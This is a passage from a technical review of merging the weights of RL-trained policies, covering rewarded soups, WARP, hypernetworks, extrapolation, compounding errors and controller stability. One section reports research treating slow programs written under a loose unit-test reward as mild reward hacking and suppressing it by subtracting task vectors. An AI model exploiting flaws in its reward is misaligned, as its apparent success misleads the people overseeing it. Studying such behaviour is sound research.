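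Controllers often standardise their sensor readings with running averages collected during training. Rame and colleagues froze these averages after training the base policy. If each specialist had kept updating its own averages, matching weights in the two networks would have multiplied inputs on different scales, and averaging the weights would have made less sense.

The merged controllers scored higher on both rewards than the weighted average of the two specialists. A controller trained directly on the equal mix (α = 0.5) did slightly better than the merged front. Changing the learning rate, the discount factor and the exploration bonus had little effect on this pattern.

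The experiment shows that averaging can work on RL-trained controllers, but under favourable conditions. Both specialists run forwards with the same body, and both started from a policy that could already run. The base policy's penalty of 0.1 also lies between theirs, so a user who wants that balance can use the base policy without merging. Merging controllers for different tasks or bodies is harder.

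### Later tests of straight-line blending

The basic result also holds for newer and larger models. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) used RL to train language models to solve programming problems, with unit tests as the reward. They trained one policy at each of six levels of strictness, all from the same supervised starting point. The loosest reward required a program to pass only tests with inputs shorter than 100. The strictest required it to pass every test, including large inputs on which slow programs run out of time.

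The strictness of the reward hardly changed how many hard problems the 32-billion-parameter model solved, but it changed how the model failed. Loose rewards led to more programs that exceeded the time or memory limit, and strict rewards led to more wrong answers and crashes. Some of the slow programs also contained bugs, but the pattern remained after Zheng and colleagues reclassified those. Interpolating between a model trained with a loose reward and one trained with a strict reward reproduced the whole trade-off from two training runs, whether the model reasoned in a single turn, called Python tools or worked as an agent in a terminal.

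The claim of Pareto-optimality has held up less well, and Rame and colleagues themselves found exceptions. In image captioning, where they trained with a variant of REINFORCE, they got a better front by interpolating through a policy trained on an equal mix of the two rewards. This fits the two-weight example, where the best compromise lies off the straight line. In image generation, they combined two rewards for attractiveness with one for safe content, and mixed-reward training beat the merge. They suspect the safety reward conflicted with the others because its detector was less likely to flag low-quality images. The image-generation models learned from a single round of offline training, so this failure is weaker evidence about on-policy RL.

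*Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) argues in general terms that specialists can differ so much that the merged policy does poorly on every reward. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that merged weights can miss the best trade-off under almost all the usual penalties for drifting from the starting policy, including the KL penalty. The proof is by counterexample, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

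The KL case helps to locate the problem. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy for reward R gives each answer a probability proportional to π_base · exp(R/β). If a policy's weights were simply its log-probabilities, averaging two specialists would give

π_merged ∝ π_base · exp((R_1 + R_2)/2β)

This is exactly the best policy for the average of the two rewards. Any loss must therefore come from how a real network turns weights into log-probabilities, for instance when changes in two successive layers multiply.

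### WARP: merging inside RL training

Blending can also be part of the training itself. RL from human feedback usually includes a KL penalty, since a policy that drifts far from its starting point tends to exploit flaws in the reward model. A strong penalty prevents this but also limits how much reward the policy can gain. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, a later paper with the same first author as *Rewarded soups*, improve this trade-off by merging weights in three ways:

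1. Moving-average anchor. The KL penalty measures drift from a running average of the policy's own weights instead of from the starting point. Each step updates the average as θ_avg ← 0.99 θ_avg + 0.01 θ, so the anchor follows the policy slowly and the constraint loosens over time.
2. Spherical interpolation. Two RL runs start from the same weights θ_init and see the prompts in different orders. In each layer, the method merges their task vectors as θ_init + [sin((1 − λ)Ω)/sin Ω] τ_1 + [sin(λΩ)/sin Ω] τ_2, where Ω is the angle between them.
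3. Step back towards the start. The next round begins from θ_init + 0.3(θ_merged − θ_init), which keeps 30% of the merged change.

The runs' task vectors were nearly orthogonal, even though both runs optimised the same reward. At a right angle and λ = 1/2, both sine ratios are about 0.71, so spherical interpolation of two vectors of length 1 gives a merged vector that also has length 1. Plain averaging would shrink it to about 0.71. Spherical interpolation consistently earned more reward than plain averaging, at a slightly higher KL divergence.

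Moving the trained weights partway back toward the starting weights loses some of the reward gain but reduces the KL divergence by a larger proportion. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance from the starting weights. A model 30% of the way from the starting weights to the trained weights would then have about 9% of the divergence, and would keep about 30% of the reward gain if reward rises linearly.

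Ramé and colleagues trained Gemma 7B with on-policy REINFORCE and compared its answers with those of Mixtral 8x7B, on a scale from −1.5 (much worse) to 1.5 (much better). A single run with the moving-average anchor scored 0.07. One round of WARP scored 0.13 and three rounds scored 0.18, after which the score stopped improving. The three rounds, with two runs each, took 46,000 RL steps in total, about five times the 9,000 in a single first-round run, so some of the gain may come from the extra training. All the runs used the same reward, so they mainly show that repeated merging can improve a policy trained on one reward, though an appendix extends the method to several.

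### Training policies so that their mixtures work

Rewarded soups relies on starting the specialists from the same weights to keep them connected. *Learning a subspace of policies for online adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (Gaya et al., 2021) instead includes the mixtures in training. It adapts PPO and A2C, both on-policy algorithms, to learn a few sets of weights called anchors. Every weighted average of the anchors, with a mixing weight α_i for anchor i, is a policy.

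One can train the mixtures as well as the anchors by drawing the mixing weights α at random, running the resulting mixture in the environment and computing its policy gradient. By the chain rule, anchor i receives α_i times this gradient. With two anchors and α = (0.3, 0.7), the second anchor moves more than twice as far as the first. Over many draws, training improves the average performance of all the mixtures, and poorly performing mixtures between the anchors directly lower that average.

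The purpose is to help an agent adapt when its environment changes. All the policies learn the same environment but react differently to changes in it, so the agent can look for a mixture that still works. Gaya and colleagues report results competitive with other adaptation methods over a large set of environments. Rame and colleagues point out that these policies learned from scratch on a single reward. Weights can therefore be made safe to average without pretraining, but this method requires training the policies together.

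*Building a Subspace of Policies for Scalable Continual Learning* (2022) applies the same idea to agents that learn one task after another. If a mixture of the existing anchors solves a new task, the agent stores only the mixing weights, which for four anchors means four numbers instead of a whole network.

For controllers with conflicting rewards, Shu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control*, train a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network. It turns the user's preferences ω into a controller's weights:

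θ(ω) = W f(ω) + b

Here f is a small network that outputs ten numbers, and W maps them to changes in the controller's tens of thousands of weights. For the first 15% of training, W is zero and PPO trains b on an equal mix of the rewards, so the policies for all trade-offs start from the same working policy, much as the humanoid specialists did. In each later round, the algorithm draws several preferences at random (six when there are two rewards), runs the controller for each, and updates the hypernetwork with the average gradient.

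Shu and colleagues compared three methods on seven simulated robot problems, and this one performed best overall while training the fewest parameters. Another of the three had stored more than 1,000 separate policies for a problem with three rewards. Shu and colleagues found that a single continuous family of policies could represent the best trade-offs efficiently, contrary to what that method's developers had argued. The family formed a curved line or surface in weight space.

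The two-weight example would predict this curve when rewards depend on different weights to different degrees. A straight line might still have done almost as well, because the hypernetwork can bend the line even where bending doesn't help.

Controllers trained separately may not share initial weights or have jointly trained mixtures. Thakar, Dixit and Tumer (2026), in *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control*, combine such controllers without merging their weights. Each controller is trained with off-policy RL, which produces a buffer of recorded experience and a critic, a network that estimates future reward. For each new trade-off, they train a new policy to copy actions from the buffers. An action gets more weight if its estimated value, averaged across the critics according to the user's preferences, is higher than that of the action the new policy would choose.

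On simulated robots, other methods starting from the same specialists needed up to 1,000 times as many samples to reach similar fronts. The procedure still needs a new training run for each trade-off. It also needs the policies, critics and experience, whereas rewarded soups needs only the specialists' weights.

### Compressing a policy into a short code

Tenedini, Zamboni and colleagues (2025), in *From Parameters to Behaviors*, replace the weights with a more compact description. They train an autoencoder, whose encoder compresses a policy's weights into a short code and whose decoder turns the code back into weights. The loss compares the actions of the original and decoded policies on a sample of states:

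loss = average over policies and states of ‖π_original(s) − π_decoded(s)‖²

The decoded weights can differ completely from the originals as long as the actions match. Each of the two networks with swapped neurons would be a perfect reconstruction of the other. In principle, one could average two policies' codes instead of their weights and avoid the problem of neuron order. This would work only if similar policies get nearby codes and the codes between them also decode to sensible policies.

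Tenedini and colleagues start with random networks that have not been trained on any reward. They score each network by how much its actions differ from those of the most similar networks, and keep only the most distinctive as training data for a decoder that turns a short code into a network. They then freeze the decoder and run policy gradient on the code to learn a specific task, so the algorithm searches over a handful of numbers instead of a whole network's weights.

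The paper reports that an autoencoder can compress policies for continuous-control tasks by up to five orders of magnitude while keeping most of their range of behaviour. It conjectures that the code length needed depends on the complexity of the environment, not the size of the network. This may limit its use for merging, because skilled RL-trained specialists may behave unlike any of the random networks the autoencoder was trained on, and it might then have no accurate code for them.

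### Going beyond the specialists

In the interpolation formula, λ can also go above 1 or below 0. At λ = 2, the result is

θ_1 + 2(θ_2 − θ_1) = θ_base + 2τ_2 − τ_1

Suppose both specialists learned a shared skill s from RL, so that their task vectors are τ_1 = s + u and τ_2 = s + v. Extrapolating to 2τ_2 − τ_1 then changes the base by s + 2v − u. The shared skill keeps its original size, and only the difference between the specialists grows. Doubling a single task vector would double the shared skill too.

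Zheng and colleagues used this to discourage a model from writing slow programs, which they treated as a mild form of reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the reward). The loose reward encourages slow programs, so the vector θ_loose − θ_strict should point towards writing them. Subtracting it from the strict model should suppress them further than the strict reward did. Ilharco and colleagues had already subtracted task vectors from supervised models to reduce unwanted behaviour.

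The subtraction worked over a fairly wide range of λ, where λ = 0 is the loose model and λ = 1 is the strict one. In the main experiment, the share of problems solved stayed nearly flat from λ = −0.5 to 1.5, and the kinds of failure kept shifting beyond the two trained models in the same direction as between them. Outside that range, the model increasingly used up its token limit without producing a valid answer, and it solved fewer problems. The stable range was narrower for the 7-billion-parameter model.

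At λ = 2, correct programs also ran faster. On the 141 medium and hard problems that both the strict and the extrapolated model solved, the extrapolated model's programs were 1.14 times as fast on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.04 to 1.27. Where the strict model's program took more than a second, they were 1.30 times as fast on average. But the extrapolated model gave more wrong answers on hard problems.

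Even when the success rate was steady, the problems the models solved also changed considerably with λ. Of the hard problems, 24.4% were solvable at every λ tested, 28.5% at none and 47.2% only at some. A user who can run many attempts could therefore spread them over several values of λ. With 250 attempts per problem, a pool of five such models did 3.3% better than the best single model. However, Zheng and colleagues chose that pool using the same problems they tested it on. Pools chosen on one set of problems helped on a newer set only when the number of attempts was large.

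Extrapolation has given mixed results elsewhere. Rame and colleagues found in image captioning that a negative mixing weight can lower the corresponding reward. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) applied the same formula to two versions of a traffic scenario generator, one tuned for realism and the other for dangerous situations. Performance dropped sharply when the mixing weight was outside the range from 0 to 1, while adding multiples of a preference's own vector was more stable. One possible reason is that the formula subtracts the other specialist's task vector, which does harm if the two specialists share little. Zheng and colleagues, whose models differed only in how strict their tests were, stress that extrapolation makes sense only when the runs differ along one such axis.

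Some researchers extrapolate from a single RL run to reduce the training needed. ExPO, one of the methods compared in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026), multiplies the weight change between the start and a partly trained checkpoint by a fixed factor. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) extrapolates the model's output scores for each token instead of its weights. This raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 41.9% with standard RL to 44.6%, and on LiveCodeBench from 17.9% to 19.8%. Because this method doesn't change the weights, its results don't show that scaling up task vectors would work equally well.

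These experiments extrapolated models that produce text or traffic scenarios, not RL-trained controllers that drive a robot's joints. For the humanoid, the combined reward still shows what extrapolation would aim for. At λ = 2, it is 2R_2 − R_1 = velocity − 2Σ_t a_t², which favors an even more cautious runner. At λ = −0.5, it is velocity + 0.5Σ_t a_t², which rewards large actions. Extrapolated weights may not produce either behavior, and extrapolating too far may make the humanoid fall over, whereas a language model would write an invalid answer.

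## Why a merged controller can fail when its actions feed back

A controller's action moves the robot, and the robot's new position becomes part of the controller's next observation. A small error in one action therefore changes the input to every later action, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photograph has no effect on the next. The error can also push the robot into postures that did not occur in any specialist's training. Loss barriers, cosines and sign conflicts describe a network's weights or its outputs on fixed inputs, so they can all look good even when the merged controller makes the robot fall.

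### Compounding errors

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this feedback can cost a policy trained by imitation. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. Suppose that a task lasts T steps and that each step costs between 0 and 1. On the states that the expert visits, the learned policy π chooses a different action from the expert π* with average probability ε. If J is the expected total cost, then

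J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The policy has T chances to make a first mistake, so the probability of making one is at most Tε. After that mistake it may be in states that the expert never demonstrated, where it can go wrong at every remaining step, making up to T mistakes in total. Multiplying the two gives a bound of T²ε on the expected number of mistakes.

With T = 500 and ε = 0.01%, a classifier would mislabel an average of 0.05 images out of 500, while the policy's extra cost could reach 25. The bound is tight, meaning that the extra cost grows this fast in some problems. But at ε = 1% the bound is 2,500, which is uninformative because the task's total cost cannot exceed 500.

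A robot that acts 50 times a second takes 500 steps in ten seconds. If each step carries an independent 1% chance of a fatal error, such as a fall, the robot survives all 500 steps with probability 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. A 90% chance of survival would require an error rate of about 0.02% per step. Real errors are neither independent nor always fatal, so this is only an illustration.

The bound holds however π was obtained, so it also applies to merging, with a specialist as the expert and the merged controller as π. This is true even if the specialist was trained with RL. On-policy RL lets each specialist practise recovering from its own mistakes, but the merged controller makes different mistakes and hasn't been trained on the states they lead to.

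Ross and colleagues also prove a better bound, uTε, which grows only linearly with T if u stays fixed. Here ε is the error rate on the states the learned policy visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small. Their algorithm, DAgger, lowers ε by running the learned policy, asking the expert what it would have done in the states visited, and retraining on all the answers so far. On-policy distillation works in much the same way, so running a merged controller and having the specialists label the states it reaches may be one way to repair it.

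### When actions are continuous

The T²ε bound counts any action that differs from the expert's as wrong. This makes sense for a language model, which chooses from a fixed list of tokens. If merging lowers the probability of the best token from 90% to 80%, a model that always picks the most likely token still writes the same text. But a motor torque can take any value, so a merged controller will almost never match a specialist exactly, and its ε will be close to 1 even if every torque is off by only a thousandth.

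Measuring the size of the error instead doesn't restore the guarantee. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed a family of problems in which disturbances die out exponentially, both when the system runs alone and when the expert controls it. A policy can learn to match the expert closely on the expert's own states. But for any method that learns only from demonstrations and produces a smooth policy without state-dependent randomness, the family includes a problem where the error when the policy runs grows at least as fast as 1.05^H over H steps, up to a cap. At 100 steps, that is a factor of about 130. The result covers behaviour cloning (plain supervised imitation) and offline RL, but not learners that keep interacting with the system.

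The theorem isn't about merging, but its main idea is relevant. Simchowitz and colleagues show that two controllers can each stabilise their own system and destabilise the other's. A one-dimensional case is easy to build. Take the systems

x_next = 0.5x + u and x_next = 0.5x − u

where u is the action, as if someone had wired the second motor backwards. The controller u = −0.9x turns the first system into x_next = −0.4x, which shrinks towards zero. The controller u = 0.9x does the same for the second. If the controllers are swapped, both systems become x_next = 1.4x, and the state grows by 40% per step. A controller merged from specialists for two robots is partly the wrong controller for each. Here the average of the two always outputs zero, which is harmless only because both systems settle by themselves.

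In a simulation of one of these difficult systems, behaviour cloning accumulated large errors. Diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise, did better, and executing four or eight predicted actions before observing again helped further. Random actions, or none at all, caused larger errors at first but eventually led to smaller errors than every learned policy, because this system was also stable without control. Executing actions in chunks may also make merged policies more tolerant of errors, since errors feed back less often. However, a robot that falls over without control can't go long between observations.

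### Two good controllers with a bad average

Merging can fail even when both specialists control the same system and have the same goal. Here is an invented example small enough to check by hand. The state x has two entries, which the controller should bring to zero, and

x_next = x − Kx

where the 2 × 2 matrix K holds the controller's four weights. The base model and two specialists, written row by row, are

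K0 = [[1, 0], [0, 1]]

K1 = [[1, −4], [0, 1]]

K2 = [[1, 0], [−4, 1]]

The base model brings every state to zero in one step, and each specialist does so within two. From (1, 1), the first specialist moves the state to (4, 0) and then (0, 0), while the second moves it to (0, 4) and then (0, 0).

Their average is [[1, −2], [−2, 1]]. The closed-loop matrix, which takes each state to the next, is then [[0, 2], [2, 0]], so the state goes from (1, 1) to (2, 2) to (4, 4) and keeps doubling. Its eigenvalues are 2 and −2, and a linear system settles only if all its eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in magnitude. The first specialist moves four times the second entry into the first position, then removes it with its next action. The second specialist does the reverse. The average does half of each, so each step replaces each entry with twice the other and removes neither value.

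None of the usual weight measurements gives a warning. The first task vector changes only the top-right weight, by −4, and the second changes only the bottom-left weight, by −4. Their supports don't overlap, their cosine is 0 and they have no sign conflict. Rules that prevent dilution make the result worse, because they keep both changes at full size:

| Controller | Largest eigenvalue, in magnitude | State after ten steps from (1, 1) |
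|---|---|---|
| Base model or either specialist | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 0.2 | 0.8 | (0.11, 0.11) |
| Plain average (λ = 0.5) | 2 | (1,024, 1,024) |
| TIES or RAM, unscaled | 4 | (1,048,576, 1,048,576) |

The eigenvalues are 4λ and −4λ, so task arithmetic is stable only for λ below 0.25. Testing each task vector separately wouldn't reveal this limit, because adding either one alone is stable at any λ.

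The loss barrier doesn't reveal the problem either, because this controller's output is linear in its weights. On any fixed set of states and target actions, the average controller's squared error is therefore at most the average of the two specialists' errors. *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also defines a performance barrier, which uses reward or success rate instead of loss. This barrier would reveal the failure, but measuring it requires running the merged controllers.

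### The set of stabilising controllers

Control theorists already knew that averaging stabilising controllers can fail. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Fazel, Ge and colleagues, 2018) studies linear systems x_next = Ax + Bu with the controller u = −Kx, where K is called the gain. The cost adds up squared states and squared actions over infinite time, and is infinite if K makes the system unstable. The paper shows that two gains can both have finite cost while their midpoint has infinite cost, so the set of stabilising gains is not convex. It states this for systems with at least three state variables, but the example above shows that two are enough.

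A merged controller can perform badly even when it is stable. *Convergence and sample complexity of gradient methods* (2019) contains a similar 2 × 2 pair in continuous time, where a small number ε sets how close the midpoint is to instability. Disturbances fade at a rate of 1 under either original controller, but at the midpoint the slowest part fades at a rate of ε. With ε = 0.1, the merged controller is still stable but takes about ten times as long to settle. As ε approaches zero, the objective it is meant to minimize grows without limit.

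Training can still work despite this shape. Fazel and colleagues prove that policy gradient methods find the best gain if they start from a stable one. The cost rises towards infinity near the edge of the stable set, so sufficiently small training steps stay inside the set, whereas merging jumps straight to a distant point, which may lie outside it. *Convergence of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Control Problem in Infinite Horizon* (2024) proves that, for a stochastic version of the problem, the stabilising gains form a connected set, so a path within the set joins any two of them. In the example, one such path goes straight from K1 back to K0 and then straight to K2, and every controller on it brings the state to zero within two steps.

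Averaging can also disable controllers with memory. Wang and colleagues explain that a linear controller with an internal state behaves the same if every number in that state changes sign, along with the weights that write and read it. Averaging the two versions sets those weights to zero, so the controller does nothing, and a system that is unstable on its own then diverges. Reordering neurons can't fix this when the internal state has only one number, because there is nothing to reorder. Wang and colleagues therefore allow any invertible matrix, including one that changes signs, when aligning linear controllers.

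Averages of linear controllers can also work well. Wang and colleagues trained memoryless controllers by imitation on simulated systems with four state variables. The tasks differed in how heavily they penalised deviations from zero. The plain average of the controllers sometimes performed as well as a controller trained on all the data or on the specific task.

### The same observation, two tasks

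Without a prompt, a controller may be unable to tell which task it faces. If two tasks need opposite actions for the same observation, as with walking forwards and backwards, averaging those actions suits neither task.

Joint training wouldn't necessarily help. If a network must predict −1 and +1 equally often from the same observation, the single output with the lowest squared error is also their average, 0. A policy that outputs a probability distribution could give each action a 50% chance, but if it samples a new action at every step, it may keep changing direction. The observation also doesn't indicate which task the user wants.

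Wang and colleagues restrict their work to tasks that the policy can identify from its observations. In their tool-use tasks, the robot observes the shapes of the tool and the object, so a spatula indicates scooping and a hammer indicates hitting.

Where the scene gives no such clue, adding a command to the observation can work even if each specialist is trained with only its own command. Suppose that a controller outputs wc + b, where c is 1 for forwards and −1 for backwards, and both weights start at 0. The forward specialist has to output 1 when c = 1. Plain gradient descent moves w and b by equal amounts, so it ends at w = ½ and b = ½. The backward specialist has to output −1 when c = −1, and ends at w = ½ and b = −½. Adding both task vectors gives w = 1 and b = 0, so the merged controller outputs 1 for forwards and −1 for backwards. The sign conflict in b helps here because it cancels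 the part of each specialist's change that ignores the command. Averaging the task vectors instead gives outputs with the right signs but half the size.

### Action scales, normalisation and output layers

The same command can also have different effects on different robots. Suppose a command of 1 moves one robot by 1 unit and another by 4 units. The ideal controllers are u = −x for the first robot and u = −0.25x for the second, since both bring the state to zero in one step. With the average controller, u = −0.625x, the first robot covers only 62.5% of the remaining distance to zero in each step, which is slow but safe. The second moves 2.5 times as far as it should, so it overshoots and ends each step 50% further from zero than it began. If both controllers had expressed their actions as distances instead of motor commands, they would have been identical and the average would have worked.

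Normalising observations can cause the same failure. Many controllers divide each sensor reading by its standard deviation during training. If the standard deviation was 2 for one specialist and 0.5 for another, weights of 2 and 0.5 give both the same response to the raw reading. Merging averages the weights to 1.25, which makes the response 0.625 times what it should be with the first specialist's normalisation and 2.5 times with the second's. Rame and colleagues avoided this in their humanoid experiment by freezing the normalisation before training the specialists. An alternative for finished specialists is to fold each network's normalisation into its first layer before merging, so that all the networks take raw readings.

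Neuron alignment doesn't correct these mismatches. Wang and colleagues' method, like Git Re-Basin, reorders hidden neurons but leaves the inputs and outputs fixed, since each has a physical meaning. If output 3 drives the knee in one network and the hip in another, a developer has to match them by hand. Output layers for robots with different numbers of joints don't have the same shape. A developer can keep a separate output layer for each robot and merge the rest, but each output layer was trained on its own specialist's hidden neurons, and merging changes what those neurons compute.

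### When feedback corrects errors

Feedback can also shrink errors. Suppose merging adds a constant error of 0.1 to every action, so that x_next = ρx + 0.1. If ρ is 0.5, the controller halves any deviation at each step, and the state settles at 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. If ρ is 1.05, the same error pushes the state past 260 within 100 steps.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a learned controller keeps its system exponentially stable, its extra cost in use is at most

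[C/(1 − ρ)] · (2 + L)

times its total action error on the expert's states. Here ρ is the factor by which disturbances shrink per step, C limits how much they can grow at first, and L limits how sharply the controller's actions change with the state. With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and L = 1, the factor is 30, whether the task lasts 50 steps or 5,000. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone made the controller, so a stable merged controller has the same protection.

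A controller that is well inside the stable set can also tolerate some error in its weights. With one state variable and x_next = x − kx, every k between 0 and 2 is stable, so k can differ from its ideal value of 1 by almost 100%. In the two-gain example, the base model stays stable under both changes together as long as each is smaller than 1, but the specialists' changes were 4. Shorter task vectors are therefore safer, though how short they need to be depends on the robot as well as the network. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that someone who knows the system's dynamics can avoid compounding errors by considering only controllers that stabilise it. A developer with an accurate simulator can do something similar when merging by choosing λ based on complete simulated runs rather than errors on recorded actions.

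## Merging small controllers

Researchers mixed the weights of RL-trained controllers years before task arithmetic existed. They used evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of policies and combine pairs of parent policies into new ones. This step, called crossover, copies each weight from one parent or the other instead of averaging the two. Like averaging, it depends on weights at the same position having similar functions in both networks.

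### Why crossover destroyed behaviour

Gangwani and Peng (2017), in *Policy Optimization by Genetic Distillation*, tested crossover on policies trained by online RL, in which the agent collects its own experience as it learns. The policies controlled HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Each policy had two hidden layers of 64 units, or about 6,000 weights, and started from its own random weights. In eight crossovers, children made by copying some weights from each parent earned very little reward. For one pair, they also plotted the states each policy visited. The child spent most of its time in states where neither parent had learned to act well.

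All the parents had learned the same running task, so conflicting skills can't explain the failure. *Proximal Distilled Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Bodnar, Day and Lió, 2019) traces it to the order of the neurons. The paper studies Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning (ERL), an algorithm that evolves a population of policies alongside an agent trained by off-policy RL. ERL's crossover exchanges whole rows of the weight matrices, so the child gets each neuron's input weights intact. But the neurons in the previous layer may come from the other parent or be in a different order, and the inherited weights then multiply the wrong signals.

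The two-neuron networks from earlier show how badly this can fail. Network A has input weights 1 and −1, and network B has −1 and 1. If the child takes its first row from A and its second from B, both its input weights are 1. The output layer has only one row, so it comes entirely from one parent, and its two weights are 1 and −1 in some order. The two neurons cancel, so the child outputs 0 for every input, although both parents output x.

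These results apply to policies trained from separate random initializations. Rame and colleagues later averaged humanoid controllers successfully after training them from a common base policy, so the results don't rule out combining RL-trained controllers in general.

### Distilling two parents into one child

Gangwani and Peng replaced the copying of weights with imitation learning. Their crossover has three steps:

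1. Train a small selector network to choose which parent should act in each state, using the 60% of the parents' recorded episodes with the highest reward.
2. Run the selector and the two parents together as one controller, and record 5,000 steps.
3. Train the child to copy the recorded actions. In each of ten rounds, run the child for 500 steps, label the states it reaches with the actions that the combined controller would have taken, and add them to the training data.

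The last step, DAgger, protects the child against compounding errors. In many of the eight crossovers, the child matched or beat the better parent.

The full algorithm alternates these crossovers with ordinary policy-gradient training. With PPO and 8 million simulated steps in total, a population of eight policies reached a final reward of 2,101 on HalfCheetah, compared with 1,766 for a single policy trained on the same number of steps. On Walker2d, a two-legged walker, the population reached 1,465 and the single policy 810. On the one-legged Hopper, the single policy did slightly better, reaching 923 compared with 903 for the population.

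Distillation accounts for only part of these gains. On two of the robots, Gangwani and Peng removed one component at a time. Reward fell to 86% of the full algorithm's when the child was just a copy of the stronger parent, and to 50% when similar policies stopped sharing their recorded experience.

Bodnar and colleagues use a critic instead of a selector. For each state in a batch of N states from the parents' recent experience, the critic estimates which parent's action will lead to more reward. The child then minimises

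loss = Σ_s ‖π_child(s) − π_best(s)‖² + (1/N) Σ_s ‖π_child(s)‖²

where π_best(s) is the action with the higher estimate. The second sum keeps the actions small so that the output units don't get stuck at their limits. Suppose one parent steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right. Averaging their actions would send the child straight into the obstacle, while the critic picks a side. This relies on both parents pursuing the same reward. With specialists for different tasks, one critic couldn't settle which action to copy, because the answer depends on the task the user wants.

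They also changed how ERL makes random mutations. Their version divides each weight's random change by the sensitivity of the policy's actions to that weight, which is

s = √( Σ_k (Σ_i ∂a_k(s_i)/∂θ)² )

where a_k(s_i) is the k-th entry of the action in state s_i. This resembles the Fisher information used in merging, but it adds up the gradients over states before squaring them. A weight that raises an action in half the states and lowers it in the other half can therefore look unimportant. Fisher information squares each gradient first, so it doesn't have this problem.

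With both changes, Bodnar and colleagues report better results than ERL, PPO and TD3 (an off-policy algorithm) on five simulated locomotion tasks. The explanation had become standard by 2021, when the review *Derivative-Free Reinforcement Learning* warned that exchanging parameters can cause a catastrophic drop in performance and described imitation as the alternative. But distillation, unlike merging, requires recorded states and further training.

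### Merging Decision Transformers

In 2023, Lawson and Qureshi combined policies by averaging their weights instead of using crossover, and worked with offline instead of online RL. They merged Decision Transformers, which predict a robot's next action from its recent states and actions, plus the total reward it should still collect. Training minimises the squared error between predicted and recorded actions. Although this counts as offline RL, it is close to imitation learning, especially when the recordings come from an expert.

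The specialists controlled HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. These robots have different joints, so each specialist kept its own input and output layers, and Lawson and Qureshi merged only the transformers between those layers. Each transformer had three layers and about 596,000 weights. In the first experiments, each started from its own random weights.

Averaging a single layer often did little harm. Averaging the MLP layers, which process each position in the sequence separately, hurt performance more than averaging the attention layers, which bring in information from earlier positions. But as Lawson and Qureshi merged more layers of the HalfCheetah and Hopper models, performance fell, and it was close to zero when they merged the whole transformer.

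Attention seemed to be an exception. Lawson and Qureshi could replace all of HalfCheetah's attention weights with Walker2d's, or the reverse, without losing any reward. One possible explanation is that the two models had learned similar attention weights. To test this, they removed attention from each model. The table gives scores before and after removal, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. The "medium" recordings come from a partly trained policy, and the "mixed" recordings combine medium and expert ones.

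| Training data | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 89.9 → 90.1 | 108.8 → 68.8 | 109.4 → 109.8 |
| Medium | 40.4 → 40.8 | 76.4 → 52.2 | 75.3 → 74.3 |
| Mixed | 88.6 → 41.5 | 108.3 → 74.1 | 109.4 → 86.9 |

The expert-trained HalfCheetah and Walker2d models hardly used attention, so swapping it between them couldn't hurt their performance. The successful swap therefore isn't evidence that the two models learned similar weights. Models trained on mixed data needed attention, perhaps because they had to infer from earlier steps which kind of policy they were copying.

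Hopper is a better test because its model used attention even with expert data. The model kept 79% of its original performance when its attention weights were averaged with HalfCheetah's, compared with 63% without attention. Averaging thus seems to have preserved some of what Hopper's attention did, even though the two networks started from different random weights.

### Merge, freeze, fine-tune

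Lawson and Qureshi added training where merging alone lost too much performance. Their method, Merge-Freeze-Finetune, averages some of the weights, freezes them, and trains the rest separately for each robot. This lets the robots' transformers share the frozen weights without pooling the robots' data. The table shows results for HalfCheetah and Hopper as a percentage of each robot's original performance. Transformer size is relative to one robot's transformer, so keeping a separate one for each robot takes 200%.

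| | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Transformer size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate transformers | 100% | 100% | 200% |
| Both use Hopper's transformer | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| Both use HalfCheetah's transformer | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Whole transformer merged, then fine-tuned | 61% | 86% | 100% |
| Attention and MLP merged, then fine-tuned | 90% | 98% | 100.26% |
| Attention merged, then fine-tuned | 101% | 101% | 166.82% |
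| Attention merged, no fine-tuning | 79% | 98% | 166.82% |

When one robot adopts the other's transformer, it trains only its own input and output layers. Merging the whole transformer leaves the same layers to train, so adoption is a good control for it. The two robots kept 74% of their performance on average when both used HalfCheetah's transformer, and 73.5% when both used the merged one. Averaging the weights therefore didn't reduce the performance loss, though it spread the loss more evenly between the robots.

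Merging only the attention and MLP layers worked much better, with an average of 94%. In that setup, each robot kept and trained its own normalisation layers, which hold 0.26% of the weights. Lawson and Qureshi didn't report a control in which one robot adopts the other's transformer and also trains its own normalisation layers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from those extra trainable weights rather than from averaging.

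### A shared start and a larger model

They then merged all three robots' models after starting them from the same weights. Nobody had a suitable pretrained robot model, so they used ChibiT, a small language model trained on Wikipedia text. They merged the attention and MLP layers and fine-tuned the rest. The average scores were:

| | Medium data | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|
| Merged, separate random starts | 58.0 | 55.6 |
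| Merged, ChibiT start | 60.2 | 66.2 |
| Merged, ChibiT start with a penalty for moving away from it | 59.1 | 69.8 |
| Joint training | 58.4 | 78.2 |
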